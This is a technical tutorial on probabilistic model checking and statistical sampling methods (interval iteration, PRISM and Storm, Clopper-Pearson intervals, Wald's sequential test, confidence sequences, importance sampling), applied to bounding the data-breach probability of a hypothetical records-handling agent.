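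Established tools have made errors of this kind. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, tested several of them on a model with only 41 states, where the correct probability is 0.5. PRISM returned about 0.194 and the model checker MRMC returned 0. The paper also reports inaccurate results on standard benchmarks that were not designed to cause errors.

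### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* addresses the stopping problem by running a second iteration from above. *Interval iteration* fixes the values of states whose probability is 0 or 1, then starts all other states at 0 in the lower iteration and at 1 in the upper one. Both iterations use the same equations, and the true value always lies between their results. The software stops when the gap between the results is smaller than the permitted error. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023), two groups discovered this rule independently, and before that all model checkers used stopping rules without a guarantee.

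For a breach by the records agent, starting in s0, the bounds develop as follows.

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0200 | 1.0000 |
| 2 | 0.0216 | 0.1086 |
| 3 | 0.0219 | 0.0373 |
| 4 | 0.0219 | 0.0239 |
| 5 | 0.0219 | 0.0222 |

A threshold check can finish before the bounds meet. After round 2, the lower bound exceeds 0.02, so P≤0.02 [F breach] must be false. After round 4, the upper bound is below 0.03, so P≤0.03 [F breach] must be true.

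In the slow chain, the gap after one round is still 0.9999, so the software cannot stop with a wrong answer. It needs about 138,000 rounds to bring the gap below one in a million. Guaranteeing the answer therefore takes longer on the models where the simple rule fails.

Expected costs need an additional step to find a starting upper bound. For probabilities that bound can be 1, but an expected number of steps can be arbitrarily large. Baier and colleagues compute a safe starting value mainly from the graph of the model, by bounding the expected number of times a run returns to each state.

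### Minimum and maximum over all policies

For an MDP without a fixed policy, the checker needs the largest or the smallest probability that any policy can produce. For the largest, the equation of each open state takes the best available action:

$$x_s = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\;x_{s'}.$$

To compute the smallest probability, the checker uses min instead of max. In each state, a policy that mixes actions at random gets a weighted average of their values, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The checker therefore only has to consider deterministic policies without memory when the property is reaching a target without a step limit.

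For the records agent, the minimum probability of a breach is 0 and the maximum is 1, so every agent lies within the range. The range describes the environment and its available actions, so we still have to check a particular agent on the chain it induces.

A narrower range can support conclusions about all agents. Sessions expire in 1 percent of deliveries, so even the best policy delivers within two steps with probability at most 0.99. No agent can therefore meet the requirement P≥0.995 [F≤2 done], however well it is trained, and the developers would have to change the session system or the requirement. By contrast, once the file store refuses unchecked releases, the maximum probability of a breach is 0, so the developers can replace the agent without repeating the check.

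The maximum is also the right quantity for designing a policy, since the computation returns the actions that achieve it. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) describes robots that operated autonomously in offices and care homes for hundreds of hours, using navigation policies computed with PRISM.

In an MDP, interval iteration needs an extra step to make the upper bound converge. Suppose an agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or make a single attempt that succeeds with probability 0.5. The maximum probability of success is 0.5, but the upper bound starts at 1 and stays there, because each round computes the value of waiting from the state's own current bound. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) shows the same problem in a longer cycle, where two states keep each other's bounds at 1. The remedy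 is to merge any states that a policy could cycle among forever into one state, keeping only the actions that lead out.

The main alternatives to value iteration are *policy iteration* and *linear programming*. Policy iteration starts with any policy, solves the equations of its induced chain, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats until nothing improves. Linear programming represents each state as a variable and each action as an inequality, then uses a general-purpose solver. It is the only one of the three methods with a known polynomial worst-case running time, while value iteration and policy iteration can take exponentially long.

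The methods rank differently in practice. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compares them on 80 benchmark problems, with a limit of 15 minutes each. An answer counted as wrong if it was off by more than 0.1 percent. Plain value iteration in the model checker Storm gave 74 correct answers, 5 wrong ones and 1 failure. The strongest linear-programming solver, Gurobi, gave 47 correct answers, 1 wrong one and 32 failures.

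The sound methods did not remove every error. Interval iteration gave no wrong answers in Storm but 12 in another tool, mcsta. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these at least partly to bugs in the code that merges cycles. Such bugs are easy to miss with the wrong benchmarks, and the experiments for the first version, *A Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (2023), included no models with cycles that needed merging. So a proof that an algorithm is sound does not by itself justify trust in a program that implements it. Running a second, independent tool on the same model is an easy additional check.

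Rounding also causes errors. Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models with two rows of states, in which each move forward has an even chance of sending the run back to the start. The correct minimum and maximum probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. With 20 states per row, value iteration with the simple stopping rule returned 0.247 and 0.500. Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but with rounded numbers they also gave wrong answers once the rows were long enough, and no solver was reliable beyond 34 states per row. Storm's exact mode, which calculates with fractions, remained correct but took longer. An agent that restarts its task after every mistake produces a chain of this kind, so a sound or exact method is worth using even if the model is small.

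### How large a model can be

PRISM users do not list states and transitions one by one. They declare variables and write rules for how these change. The records agent fits into a few lines:

```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..4] init 0;  // 0 request, 1 checked, 2 done, 3 human, 4 breach
  [] s=0 -> 0.90:(s'=1) + 0.08:(s'=0) + 0.02:(s'=4);
  [] s=1 -> 0.9504:(s'=2) + 0.0096:(s'=0) + 0.04:(s'=3);
  [] s>1 -> (s'=s);
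endmodule
label "breach" = s=4;
```

The query `P<=0.03 [ F "breach" ]` then returns "true". PRISM finds all the states the rules can produce and does the rest automatically.

This convenience makes it easy to write down enormous models, because the number of possible states is the product of the number of values each variable can take. An office running 20 copies of the records agent at once has 5<sup>20</sup> combined states, about 95 trillion. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take more than 700 terabytes. This growth, known as *state-space explosion*, is the main limit of exact checking. If the copies do not affect one another, analysing a single copy avoids the problem. If they compete for the same human reviewers, the model has to represent them together, or at least track how many are in each state.

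Regular models can nevertheless be very large. In one of the largest documented cases, *A Formal Analysis of Bluetooth Device Discovery* (Duflot, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2006) examines how long one Bluetooth device needs to find another. The searching device hops quickly through 32 radio frequencies, while the other hops slowly, sleeps between scans and waits for a random time after each reply. Depending on their clocks, the two can start in 17,179,869,184 configurations. Duflot and colleagues split these among 32 Markov chains and used PRISM to compute the expected discovery time from every configuration.

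If the search ends after one reply, each chain has about 3.4 billion states. PRISM built it in under a minute and analysed it in one or two seconds, on a workstation with 1 gigabyte of memory. It could do this because it can store a model as a decision diagram, a compressed graph in which repeated parts appear only once. PRISM's *Bluetooth Device Discovery* gives the diagrams' average size as 268 kilobytes. With two replies, the chains have about 16 times as many states, but the diagrams have about 130 times as many nodes, because the random delay after the first reply makes the behaviour less regular. Building each chain took about 80 minutes, and checking it took 165. The number of states alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model is manageable.

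The modellers also simplified the model by hand. Nothing random happens during the 2,012 time slots when the receiver sleeps, so they replaced those steps with a single transition that takes 2,012 slots. Together with similar simplifications, this reduced one model from 941 billion states to 3.4 billion, and the checking time from over 15 hours to 2 seconds. Scaling down all the time constants would not have worked, because the protocol mixes very long waits with actions that take a single slot.

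The exact computation showed that the longest expected time for two replies is 5.177 seconds, which occurs from only 518 of the 17 billion starting configurations. Sampling would probably have missed this result, because someone picking configurations at random would need about 33 million attempts on average to find one of the 518.

Automatic reductions have had mixed success. Bisimulation, for example, merges states that behave the same way. For the breach requirement, it would merge d and h. In the tests by Hartmanns and colleagues, finding such states nearly always took more time than the smaller model saved. Storing the states in a random order made value iteration two to eight times slower. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend trying a few configurations if checking a model takes too long.

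PRISM and Storm share many features. PRISM handles Markov chains in discrete and continuous time, MDPs, and models with real-time clocks or partial observation, and it can also estimate probabilities by simulation. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) presents Storm as a fast tool that users can control from Python, from building the model to extracting a policy. Storm's exact arithmetic is useful mainly for small or numerically difficult models. Within the time limit, the exact variant of value iteration solved 25 of the 80 benchmarks, while interval iteration with rounded numbers solved 77.

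### What an exact answer assumes

Calculating with fractions gives a breach probability of 125/5696 for the records agent. This value is exact, but only for the chain in the table. If the 0.02 was a guess, the result is a guess too. Parker names this as the main caveat of the field, since the guarantees depend on the model being accurate.

Varying the probabilities in the model at least shows which ones matter. If the agent still asks again with probability 0.08 but discloses carelessly more often and checks correspondingly less, the requirement P≤0.03 [F breach] fails once the probability of careless disclosure exceeds about 0.0273. Session expiry matters much less. If sessions expired in 10 percent of deliveries instead of 1 percent, the breach probability would rise only to 0.0240. Limited measurement time is therefore better spent on careless disclosures. If the probabilities are known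 only within ranges, a checker can compute bounds for the worst case. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adapts interval iteration to such models.

The states must also contain everything that affects what happens next. Duflot and colleagues derived the time to two replies from the exact distribution of the time to the first, assuming that the two waits are independent. This gave a probability of 0.455 that the receiver never sleeps before its second reply, whereas the full model gave 0.461. The waits are not independent, because a receiver that has slept before its first reply is less likely to sleep before the second. The full model captures this dependence because its states include both devices' clocks. Both probabilities depend on the assumption that every starting configuration is equally likely, but the worst-case time of 5.177 seconds does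 not.

Finally, the labels have to cover the harm the requirement is meant to limit. In the records agent's chain, only state u is labeled a breach. If the agent quoted part of the file while asking the requester to repeat the request, this would appear in the model as a harmless return to s0, and the computed probability would stay at 0.0219.

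## Estimating and testing the probability from sampled runs

The exact breach probability of the records agent comes from a table of action probabilities, but nobody has such a table for most real agents. Anyone who can run an agent can still estimate its breach probability from sampled runs, with a margin of error.

### From runs to a count

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the property, the permitted chance of error δ, and either the number of runs or a rule for when to stop.
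2. Run the agent repeatedly from the same starting conditions, with new random choices each time.
3. Mark each run 1 if it has the property and 0 if it does not.
4. Use the marks to compute an interval for the probability, or to test the probability against the threshold.

If the runs are independent and the marks are correct, each mark is like the toss of a biased coin that shows 1 with an unknown probability p. The number of 1s in k runs then has a binomial distribution, so it equals m with probability

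$$\binom{k}{m}\,p^m(1-p)^{k-m}.$$

This formula does not depend on the agent's size or inner workings. Legay and Delahaye point out that the agent doesn't need the Markov property if the requirement has no nested P operators. An agent that remembers its whole conversation is therefore no harder to sample than one without memory.

Each run's mark must be known after finitely many steps. This is easy for F breach, because the records agent closes every request with probability 1 and the mark is then final. For agents that may never stop, the usual solution is to limit the number of steps. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (Ngo and Legay, 2016) applies the method to simulated hardware and software designs. The user writes a time-bounded temporal formula, and the paper's tool generates a monitor, a small program that checks each simulation against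 the formula and returns 1 or 0.

Ngo and Legay's designs contain parallel processes but do not specify the order in which these run, so the simulator picks the next process uniformly at random. Every order can then occur, but the estimate holds only for this random scheduler, and another scheduler might choose a harmful order more often. Estimates for agents have the same limit. A breach rate measured at one temperature and on one mix of requests is weak evidence of the rate at other settings.

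### What a confidence interval has to guarantee

A method for computing confidence intervals turns the count of 1s into a range for p. Its *coverage* is the probability, before sampling, that the range will contain the true p. Coverage depends on the number of runs and on p. A method is *sound* at 95 percent confidence if its coverage is at least 95 percent for every possible p. If an interval from a sound method also extends at most ε to either side of its midpoint, the midpoint is within ε of the true p with at least 95 percent confidence. This is called a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct").

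The interval in most textbooks, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is not sound. With p̂ for the observed share of 1s, it is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/k}.$$

The formula fails near 0 and 1 because it estimates the spread of the data from the same p̂. If no run contains a breach, p̂ is 0 and the interval has width zero, which wrongly implies that breaches are impossible. The probability of seeing no breach in 100 runs of the records agent is 0.11. Mainly for this reason, the nominal 95 percent interval covers the agent's true breach probability only about 89 percent of the time. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) explain in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, for any fixed number of runs, the interval's coverage falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

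More runs do not always improve coverage. For p = 0.005, Brown and colleagues calculate that coverage rises to 0.945 at 591 runs, then drops to 0.792 at 592. It drops because, when exactly one run contains the event, the upper end of the interval falls from 0.00501 at 591 runs to 0.004997 at 592, which is below the true value. That outcome has a probability of about 0.15, which accounts for the size of the drop.

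Textbooks often permit the interval when the expected numbers of 1s and 0s are both at least 5. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still be as low as 0.875 under this rule, however large the sample. The rule also can't be checked, because it depends on the unknown p.

Sources disagree about what should replace the Wald interval. Brown and colleagues want coverage close to 95 percent and accept that it sometimes falls slightly below. They recommend three intervals, including Wilson's, which uses a normal approximation as the Wald interval does but performs much better. Budde and colleagues reject Wilson's interval as unsound because it reaches the stated confidence only on average over all values of p. Their stricter view is more convincing for a safety requirement, because an agent has one breach probability, usually a small one, and good coverage at p = 0.4 does not make up for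 poor coverage at that value.

### Two sound intervals

The simplest sound method uses a bound that Okamoto proved in 1959, a special case of what statisticians now call Hoeffding's inequality. Write X<sub>i</sub> for the mark of run i, and take any s > 0. The average p̂ exceeds p by at least ε exactly when e<sup>sΣ(X<sub>i</sub>−p)</sup> is at least e<sup>skε</sup>. A positive quantity reaches a given value with a probability of at most its mean divided by that value. Because the runs are independent, the mean here is a product of k factors, and a standard lemma shows that each factor is at most e<sup>s²/8</sup>. Therefore

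$$P(\hat p - p \ge \varepsilon) \;\le\; e^{ks^2/8 - sk\varepsilon} \;=\; e^{-2k\varepsilon^2} \quad\text{for } s = 4\varepsilon.$$

The same bound holds for an error in the other direction. Together the two errors have a probability of at most 2e<sup>−2kε²</sup>, which is no more than δ if

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 95 percent confidence and an error of 0.01, this gives 18,445 runs. Halving the error ε quadruples the number of runs, but reducing δ from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises the confidence to 99.5 percent, takes only 62 percent more.

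The bound holds for every p, so it must cover the worst case, p = 0.5, where the marks vary most. The variance of a single mark is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.021 for the records agent. The width of Okamoto's interval depends only on the number of runs, so the interval is no narrower for the records agent.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* works with the binomial distribution directly. After m breaches in k runs, its upper limit p<sub>U</sub> is the breach probability at which m or fewer breaches would have a probability of exactly δ/2:

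$$\sum_{i=0}^{m}\binom{k}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{k-i} = \delta/2.$$

The lower limit is the value of p at which m or more breaches would have probability δ/2. If there are no breaches, the lower limit is 0, and if every run is a breach, the upper limit is 1. The method is sound because the true p can lie above the upper limit only if the count is unusually low for that p, which happens with probability at most δ/2. The same argument applies to the lower limit, with an unusually high count. Statisticians often call the interval "exact", but *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) notes that the name is slightly misleading. Counts are whole numbers, so coverage is often higher than the stated confidence.

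Meggendorfer and colleagues also prove that the interval is widest when half the runs are 1s, so one can calculate in advance how many runs are enough in every case. For 95 percent confidence and an error of 0.01, 9,701 runs are enough, about half of Okamoto's number. If p is far from one half, the same number of runs gives a much narrower interval. For the records agent, the error would be about 0.003.

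The table compares the two methods at 95 percent confidence, for counts close to what the records agent would produce.

| Runs | Breaches | Okamoto | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 to 0.156 | 0.002 to 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 0 to 0.065 | 0.014 to 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 219 | 0.008 to 0.035 | 0.019 to 0.025 |

Only the last Clopper-Pearson interval lies entirely below the threshold of 0.03. If the observed share of breaches equals the true probability, Clopper-Pearson needs fewer than 2,000 runs to get its upper limit below 0.03, while Okamoto's method needs about 28,000.

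When the user asks for a certain precision, a two-step method can avoid choosing the sample size for the worst case. Suppose the first 1,000 runs of the records agent contain 22 breaches. A 99 percent confidence interval for the breach probability ends at about 0.037 and accounts for one percentage point of the permitted 5 percent chance of error. The second sample then only has to be large enough for probabilities up to 0.037. With the remaining four percentage points, estimating the probability to within 0.01 takes roughly 1,600 further runs.

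### What the tools compute by default

Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of current statistical model checkers. When the user fixes the number of runs, 5 of 8 tools used a sound method, and three of these five used Okamoto's bound, which requires more runs than necessary. When the user specifies a precision and the tool sets the number of runs, only 2 of 10 used a sound method, in both cases Okamoto's bound. PRISM used an interval based on Student's t-distribution in both settings, which, like the Wald interval, is unreliable for probabilities near 0 and 1. UPPAAL SMC used the Clopper-Pearson interval for a fixed number of runs. For a specified precision, it recomputed the interval after every run and stopped once it was narrow enough, which is unsound even though each interval is sound on its own.

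The survey covers tool versions from 2024 and earlier, and defaults change. Budde and colleagues' own tool, MODES, briefly used Wilson's interval with a correction for counts being whole numbers, but now uses Clopper-Pearson. Meggendorfer and colleagues had listed the corrected interval as sound, but Budde and colleagues report that its coverage is slightly too low at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1, as it is for rare breaches. Anyone who relies on a tool's interval should therefore check which method produced it, or compute a Clopper-Pearson interval from the two counts, which most statistics libraries can do.

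### Why averages are harder

Expected rewards, such as the expected number of steps or cost of a run, are harder to estimate than the probability of a breach. A run either contains a breach or does not, but its number of steps or its cost can be arbitrarily large, so a few runs that the sample misses may dominate the average. Budde and colleagues give an example where one run in a thousand determines the expected reward. With 500 runs, the usual normal interval for an average covered the true value only about 39 percent of the time, which is the probability that the sample contains at least one of the rare runs.

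A sound interval for an average therefore needs an upper limit on the reward of a single run. Budde and colleagues recommend combining such a limit with the *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality* (DKW). For every value x, it compares the observed share of runs with a reward of at most x, F̂(x), with the true probability F(x):

$$P\Big(\sup_x |\hat F(x) - F(x)| > \varepsilon\Big) \le 2e^{-2k\varepsilon^2}.$$

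With confidence 1 − δ, all the observed shares are therefore simultaneously within ε of their true values. Raising the smallest rewards, those of a fraction ε of the runs, to the upper limit gives the highest average compatible with the data. Reducing the largest rewards, again for a fraction ε of the runs, to the lower limit gives the lowest average.

Suppose the office's software closes every request after at most 100 steps. With 10,000 runs and 95 percent confidence, ε is 0.0136. If the observed step counts match the records agent's true distribution, the DKW interval for the average is 2.04 to 3.43 steps. The lower end is close to the true average of 2.08, but the upper end is too high to confirm the requirement of at most 2.5 steps. The upper end is high because it must allow for 1.36 percent of runs lasting 100 steps. If the software closed requests after 20 steps, the upper end would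 be 2.34, which would confirm the requirement. Hoeffding's inequality gives the same upper end but a lower end of 0.74, which is useless because every run takes at least one step.

The textbook method also fails on ordinary models. Budde and colleagues tested it on 44 benchmark cases, drawing 5,000 samples of 1,000 runs for each. The nominal 95 percent interval had significantly too low coverage in 10 cases, with a minimum of 90.8 percent. DKW's coverage was never too low, and in a further comparison its intervals were on average 1.7 times narrower than Hoeffding's. If no limit on the reward is known, DKW can still give a sound lower bound, but sampling alone cannot give an upper bound.

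### Testing against a threshold

Checking the requirement P≤0.03 [F breach] only requires knowing which side of 0.03 the probability is on. A sound interval can therefore give the answer "yes" if it lies entirely below 0.03, "no" if it lies entirely above, and "unknown" if it contains 0.03. Reijsbergen, De Boer and colleagues describe this connection between intervals and hypothesis tests in *On Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Model Checking*, and observe that tools sometimes implement the two as if they were unrelated.

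A common shortcut is to run the agent a number of times and pass it if nothing goes wrong. If the true breach probability is 0.03 or more, 99 runs without a breach have a probability of at most 0.97<sup>99</sup>, or 0.049. So 99 clean runs exclude a rate of 0.03 or more at 95 percent confidence. (The two-sided interval splits its permitted error between both ends and would need 122.)

This test rarely approves a bad agent, but it also rejects most good ones. The records agent meets the requirement, but it completes 99 runs without a breach only about 11 percent of the time. When it fails, the test has shown only that the sample was too small for an agent that is allowed some mistakes, not that the agent is unsafe. A fixed test that excludes 0.03 at the same confidence and passes this agent 90 percent of the time needs roughly 3,400 runs.

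A test thus has to limit the probability of rejecting an agent that meets the requirement to α, and the probability of accepting one that does not to β. The two limits cannot both be small for agents very close to the threshold, because no realistic sample can distinguish a breach probability of 0.0299 from one of 0.0301. The test therefore uses an *indifference region*, a band around the threshold where either answer is acceptable. With a region from p<sub>0</sub> = 0.02 to p<sub>1</sub> = 0.04, α applies to agents with a breach probability of at most 0.02, and β to those with a breach probability of at least 0.04.

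If both error rates are set at 0.05, a fixed plan needs about 780 runs and accepts the agent if there are at most 22 breaches. Legay and Delahaye call this a single sampling plan. It is inefficient because a tester who follows it literally continues to the last run even after a twenty-third breach has settled the verdict.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced a test that decides after each run whether to stop. His *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT) compares how probable the results so far would be at p<sub>1</sub> and at p<sub>0</sub>. After m runs with d breaches, the ratio is

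$$\frac{p_1^{\,d}(1-p_1)^{m-d}}{p_0^{\,d}(1-p_0)^{m-d}}.$$

A high ratio is evidence for the higher breach rate, p<sub>1</sub>. The test rejects the agent when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). Between these limits it takes another run. (Legay and Delahaye's overview prints the two decisions the wrong way round, which matters to anyone who implements the test from it.)

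It is easier to follow the logarithm of the ratio, because each run then adds a fixed amount. For p<sub>0</sub> = 0.02, p<sub>1</sub> = 0.04 and error rates of 0.05:

- A breach adds ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693.
- A clean run adds ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.0206.
- The test rejects at ln 19 = 2.944 and accepts at −2.944.

An agent with no breaches passes after 143 runs. One breach offsets about 34 clean runs, so an agent with a single breach passes after 178 runs in total. Five breaches within the first 30 runs lead to rejection.

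The limits come from bounding the error rates. Any sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least 19 times as probable at p<sub>1</sub> as at p<sub>0</sub>. The total probability of rejection at p<sub>1</sub> cannot exceed 1, so at p<sub>0</sub> it is at most 1/19, or 0.053. This is slightly more than the intended 0.05, but Wald showed that the sum of the two actual error rates never exceeds α + β. In practice both rates are usually lower than intended, because the last run tends to carry the ratio past the limit. Legay and Delahaye cite an example with intended error rates of 0.2 and 0.1, where 10,000 simulated tests gave actual rates of about 0.175 and 0.082.

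Wald's approximate formulas show how the test would treat agents with different breach probabilities. They ignore the overshoot at the end.

| True breach probability | Chance of acceptance | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | over 99.9% | 220 |
| 0.020 | 95% | 420 |
| 0.0219 (records agent) | 90% | 480 |
| 0.029 | 50% | 610 |
| 0.040 | 5% | 330 |

The average number of runs is always below the fixed plan's 780, although a single test can need more. The test reaches a verdict soonest when an agent is clearly good or clearly bad.

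The records agent's true probability of 0.0219 lies inside the indifference region. The agent meets the requirement of 0.03, but the test rejects it about one time in ten. This can happen because the 5 percent error rate applies only to agents outside the region. With a narrower region from 0.025 to 0.035, the agent would fall outside it and pass more than 99 percent of the time, but the test would take about 1,100 runs on average. Narrowing the region would also raise the average for an agent near the middle from about 610 runs to 2,500.

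In PRISM, the user sets delta, which is half the width of the region, and a single value for both error rates. A delta of 0.01 around 0.03 gives a region from 0.02 to 0.04. Any report of the result should state delta, because "true" here means only that the test has ruled out probabilities of 0.04 or more, at the stated error rate. If 0.03 is a firm limit, the region should not extend above it, and could run from 0.02 to 0.03, for example.

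Testing several requirements raises the chance of wrongly rejecting a good agent. Suppose an agent has to pass one test for P≤0.03 [F breach] and another for P≥0.9 [F done]. An agent that clearly violates one requirement passes both tests with probability at most β, because it must pass the test for that requirement. But an agent that meets both requirements can be wrongly rejected by either test, with a total probability of up to 2α. Legay and Delahaye give the smaller of the two individual error rates for this case, which cannot be right in general. Two independent tests that each wrongly reject 5 percent of good agents together reject 9.75 percent. Halving α in each test brings the bound back to α, even if both tests use the same runs.

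### Stopping when the result looks good

The SPRT allows a decision after every run because its limits account for repeated checks, which ordinary confidence intervals do not. Suppose an agent's breach probability is just above 0.03, so it violates the requirement. Its developers run it 99 times, where zero breaches would exclude 0.03 at 95 percent confidence. If there is a breach, they continue to 157 runs, where a total of one would be few enough. If there are more by then, they continue to 208 runs, where a total of two would be few enough.

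Each of these tests alone would pass the agent less than 5 percent of the time. The chance that at least one of them passes it is 7.5 percent after the second look and 9.3 percent after the third, and it keeps growing with further looks. The developers can raise this chance without intending to cheat, just by continuing after a disappointing result and stopping after a good one.

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that if sampling continues forever, then for some true probabilities, intervals of the usual width that contain the observed average will, with probability 1, exclude the true value at some point. The proof uses the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far an average strays from its true value over an endless series of trials. The average converges to the true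 value, but it keeps occasionally straying slightly too far for an interval designed to be checked only once.

Stopping once the interval is narrow enough does not favour either verdict, but it can still invalidate the confidence guarantee, depending on the method. The width of Okamoto's interval depends only on the number of runs, so one can calculate the stopping point in advance and the guarantee still holds. The width of a Wald or Clopper-Pearson interval also depends on the results. A Wald interval has width zero after a single clean run, so without a minimum number of runs the procedure would stop there. Clopper-Pearson fails less severely, but Budde and colleagues calculated that its coverage falls below the stated 90 percent for some values of p when it stops at an error of 0.05. In their 44 reward benchmarks, stopping a normal interval by its width reduced coverage to as little as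 72.3 percent, at a stated confidence of 95 percent.

*Confidence sequences* repair this by making a stronger promise. An ordinary method guarantees, for each number of runs t separately, that its interval I<sub>t</sub> contains p with probability at least 1 − δ. A confidence sequence C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub>, ... guarantees that all its intervals contain p at the same time:

$$P(p \in C_t \text{ for every } t) \ge 1-\delta.$$

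The guarantee covers all the intervals, so one can check the current interval after every run and stop for any reason.

The simplest construction divides the permitted error probability δ among the planned looks. One choice gives look i a share of 6δ/(π²i²), and these shares add up to δ over infinitely many looks. For δ = 0.05, the first look gets 0.030, the second 0.0076 and the third 0.0034. The developers in the example would then need 115 clean runs at their first look instead of 99.

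Spending the error budget too quickly can keep the intervals from shrinking to a point. Kueffner and colleagues prove that this happens when the permitted error probability is halved at each look and the looks are equally spaced. With Okamoto's interval and a look every 100 runs, the error margin would stay above 0.058 however long sampling continued, because the increasingly strict confidence level would offset the gain from additional runs.

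A more efficient construction develops Wald's idea further. Before each run, a forecaster uses only the earlier runs to predict how likely a breach is. For every candidate value q, one then multiplies together, over all runs, the ratio

(probability the forecaster gave to the actual result) / (probability of that result if p = q).

If q is the true value, the expected value of this product stays at 1 whatever the forecasts are. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the product ever exceeds 1/δ is then at most δ. The sets of candidates whose product has not exceeded 1/δ after each run therefore form a confidence sequence. The SPRT also multiplies ratios, but it uses a fixed p<sub>1</sub>, chosen in advance, instead of the forecast.

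A simple forecaster predicts a breach with probability (d + 1)/(t + 2) after d breaches in t runs. After t clean runs, its product for q = 0.03 is 1/((t + 1) × 0.97<sup>t</sup>). This exceeds 20, the limit for 95 percent confidence, after 284 runs. That is more than twice the 122 clean runs that a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval needs in a single look, because the product test remains valid when the results are checked after every run.

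With 219 breaches in 10,000 runs, the same method gives an interval from about 0.016 to 0.029, compared with 0.019 to 0.025 for Clopper-Pearson. Both exclude 0.03, but only the wider interval remains valid if the developers chose to stop at 10,000 because they liked the result. Clopper-Pearson is better when the number of runs is fixed beforehand. Confidence sequences are more useful when each run takes a lot of time or computation and the developers want to stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Kueffner and colleagues used their tool to estimate the unknown transition probabilities of an MDP, and it needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than the previous state of the art.

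## Rare failures, unlimited horizons and nested requirements

The office that accepts one breach a month in 10,000 requests needs a threshold of 0.0001. Counting breaches in sampled runs is expensive at that level. At a threshold of 0.03, 99 runs without a breach were enough for 95 percent confidence. For a general threshold θ, (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup> must be at most 0.05, which takes

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\theta)} \approx \frac{3}{\theta}$$

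clean runs. That is 29,956 runs for a threshold of 0.0001 and about 3.0 million for one in a million. An agent with half the permitted rate, 0.00005, gets through 29,956 runs without a breach only about 22 percent of the time.

Plain sampling also runs into difficulty when a requirement has no step limit, or when it contains one P operator inside another.

### Measuring error relative to the probability

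An estimate that is accurate to within 0.01 cannot distinguish a probability of one in a thousand from one in a billion. For rare failures, a more useful measure is the *relative error*, the standard error divided by the failure probability p. With k ordinary runs it is √((1 − p)/(kp)), so a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100/p runs. That is about 4,500 runs for the records agent, 100 million for a failure with probability one in a million, and 100 billion for one in a billion.

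Averaging probabilities instead of counting failures can sometimes eliminate most of these runs. Each time the records agent is in s0, it discloses the file immediately with probability 0.02. If we add 0.02 to a run's score for each visit to s0, whether or not a breach follows, the expected score equals the breach probability. These scores vary much less than scores of 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise, so about 9 runs give a relative error of 10 percent.

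*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to find how often a language model's output contains a particular token, and obtains reliable reference values down to 10<sup>-9</sup>. But the method requires a failure whose probability can be read directly at each step. A harmful tool call may not meet this requirement, because it consists of many tokens and a judge may recognise it only when the text is complete.

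### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes the failure more common and then corrects for the change:

1. Build a changed version of the agent that fails more often.
2. Sample runs from the changed agent and mark the failures.
3. Give each run a weight, its probability under the original agent divided by its probability under the changed one.
4. Add up the weights of the failed runs and divide by the total number of runs.

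The estimate is correct on average if every failure possible for the original agent is also possible for the changed one. If only the agent changes, the environment's probabilities cancel out of the weights, so the weights can be computed without knowing how often sessions expire.

Suppose a stricter records agent discloses an unchecked file only if it skips the identity check and then dismisses a warning from the file store in the same run. Each mistake has probability 0.001, so the probability of a breach is one in a million. A changed agent makes each mistake with probability 0.5, so a quarter of its runs end in a breach. Weighting each of these breaches by (0.001/0.5)², or 0.000004, corrects for the change, since a quarter of that weight is one in a million. Estimating the original agent's breach probability with a relative error of 10 percent takes 300 runs of the changed agent, instead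 of 100 million runs of the original.

Suppose the agent also has a 0.000004 probability of checking the identity correctly but then sending the file to a wrong address. The true breach probability is then about 0.000005. In 300 runs of the changed agent, the chance of seeing this second kind of breach is about 0.0006, so the estimate will almost certainly be 0.000001, a fifth of the true value. Nothing in the data looks wrong, because all the observed breaches have the same weight. The average over many experiments is still correct, but only because a very few of them give estimates that are far too high.

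Yang and colleagues warn of this problem. A common diagnostic, the effective sample size, falls when a few runs carry most of the weight. It can be high even when the sample misses whole groups of failures, because it uses only the weights of observed runs. Weights also vary more in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of about 3.2 after 1,000 tokens. Weights then typically differ by factors of 20 or more.

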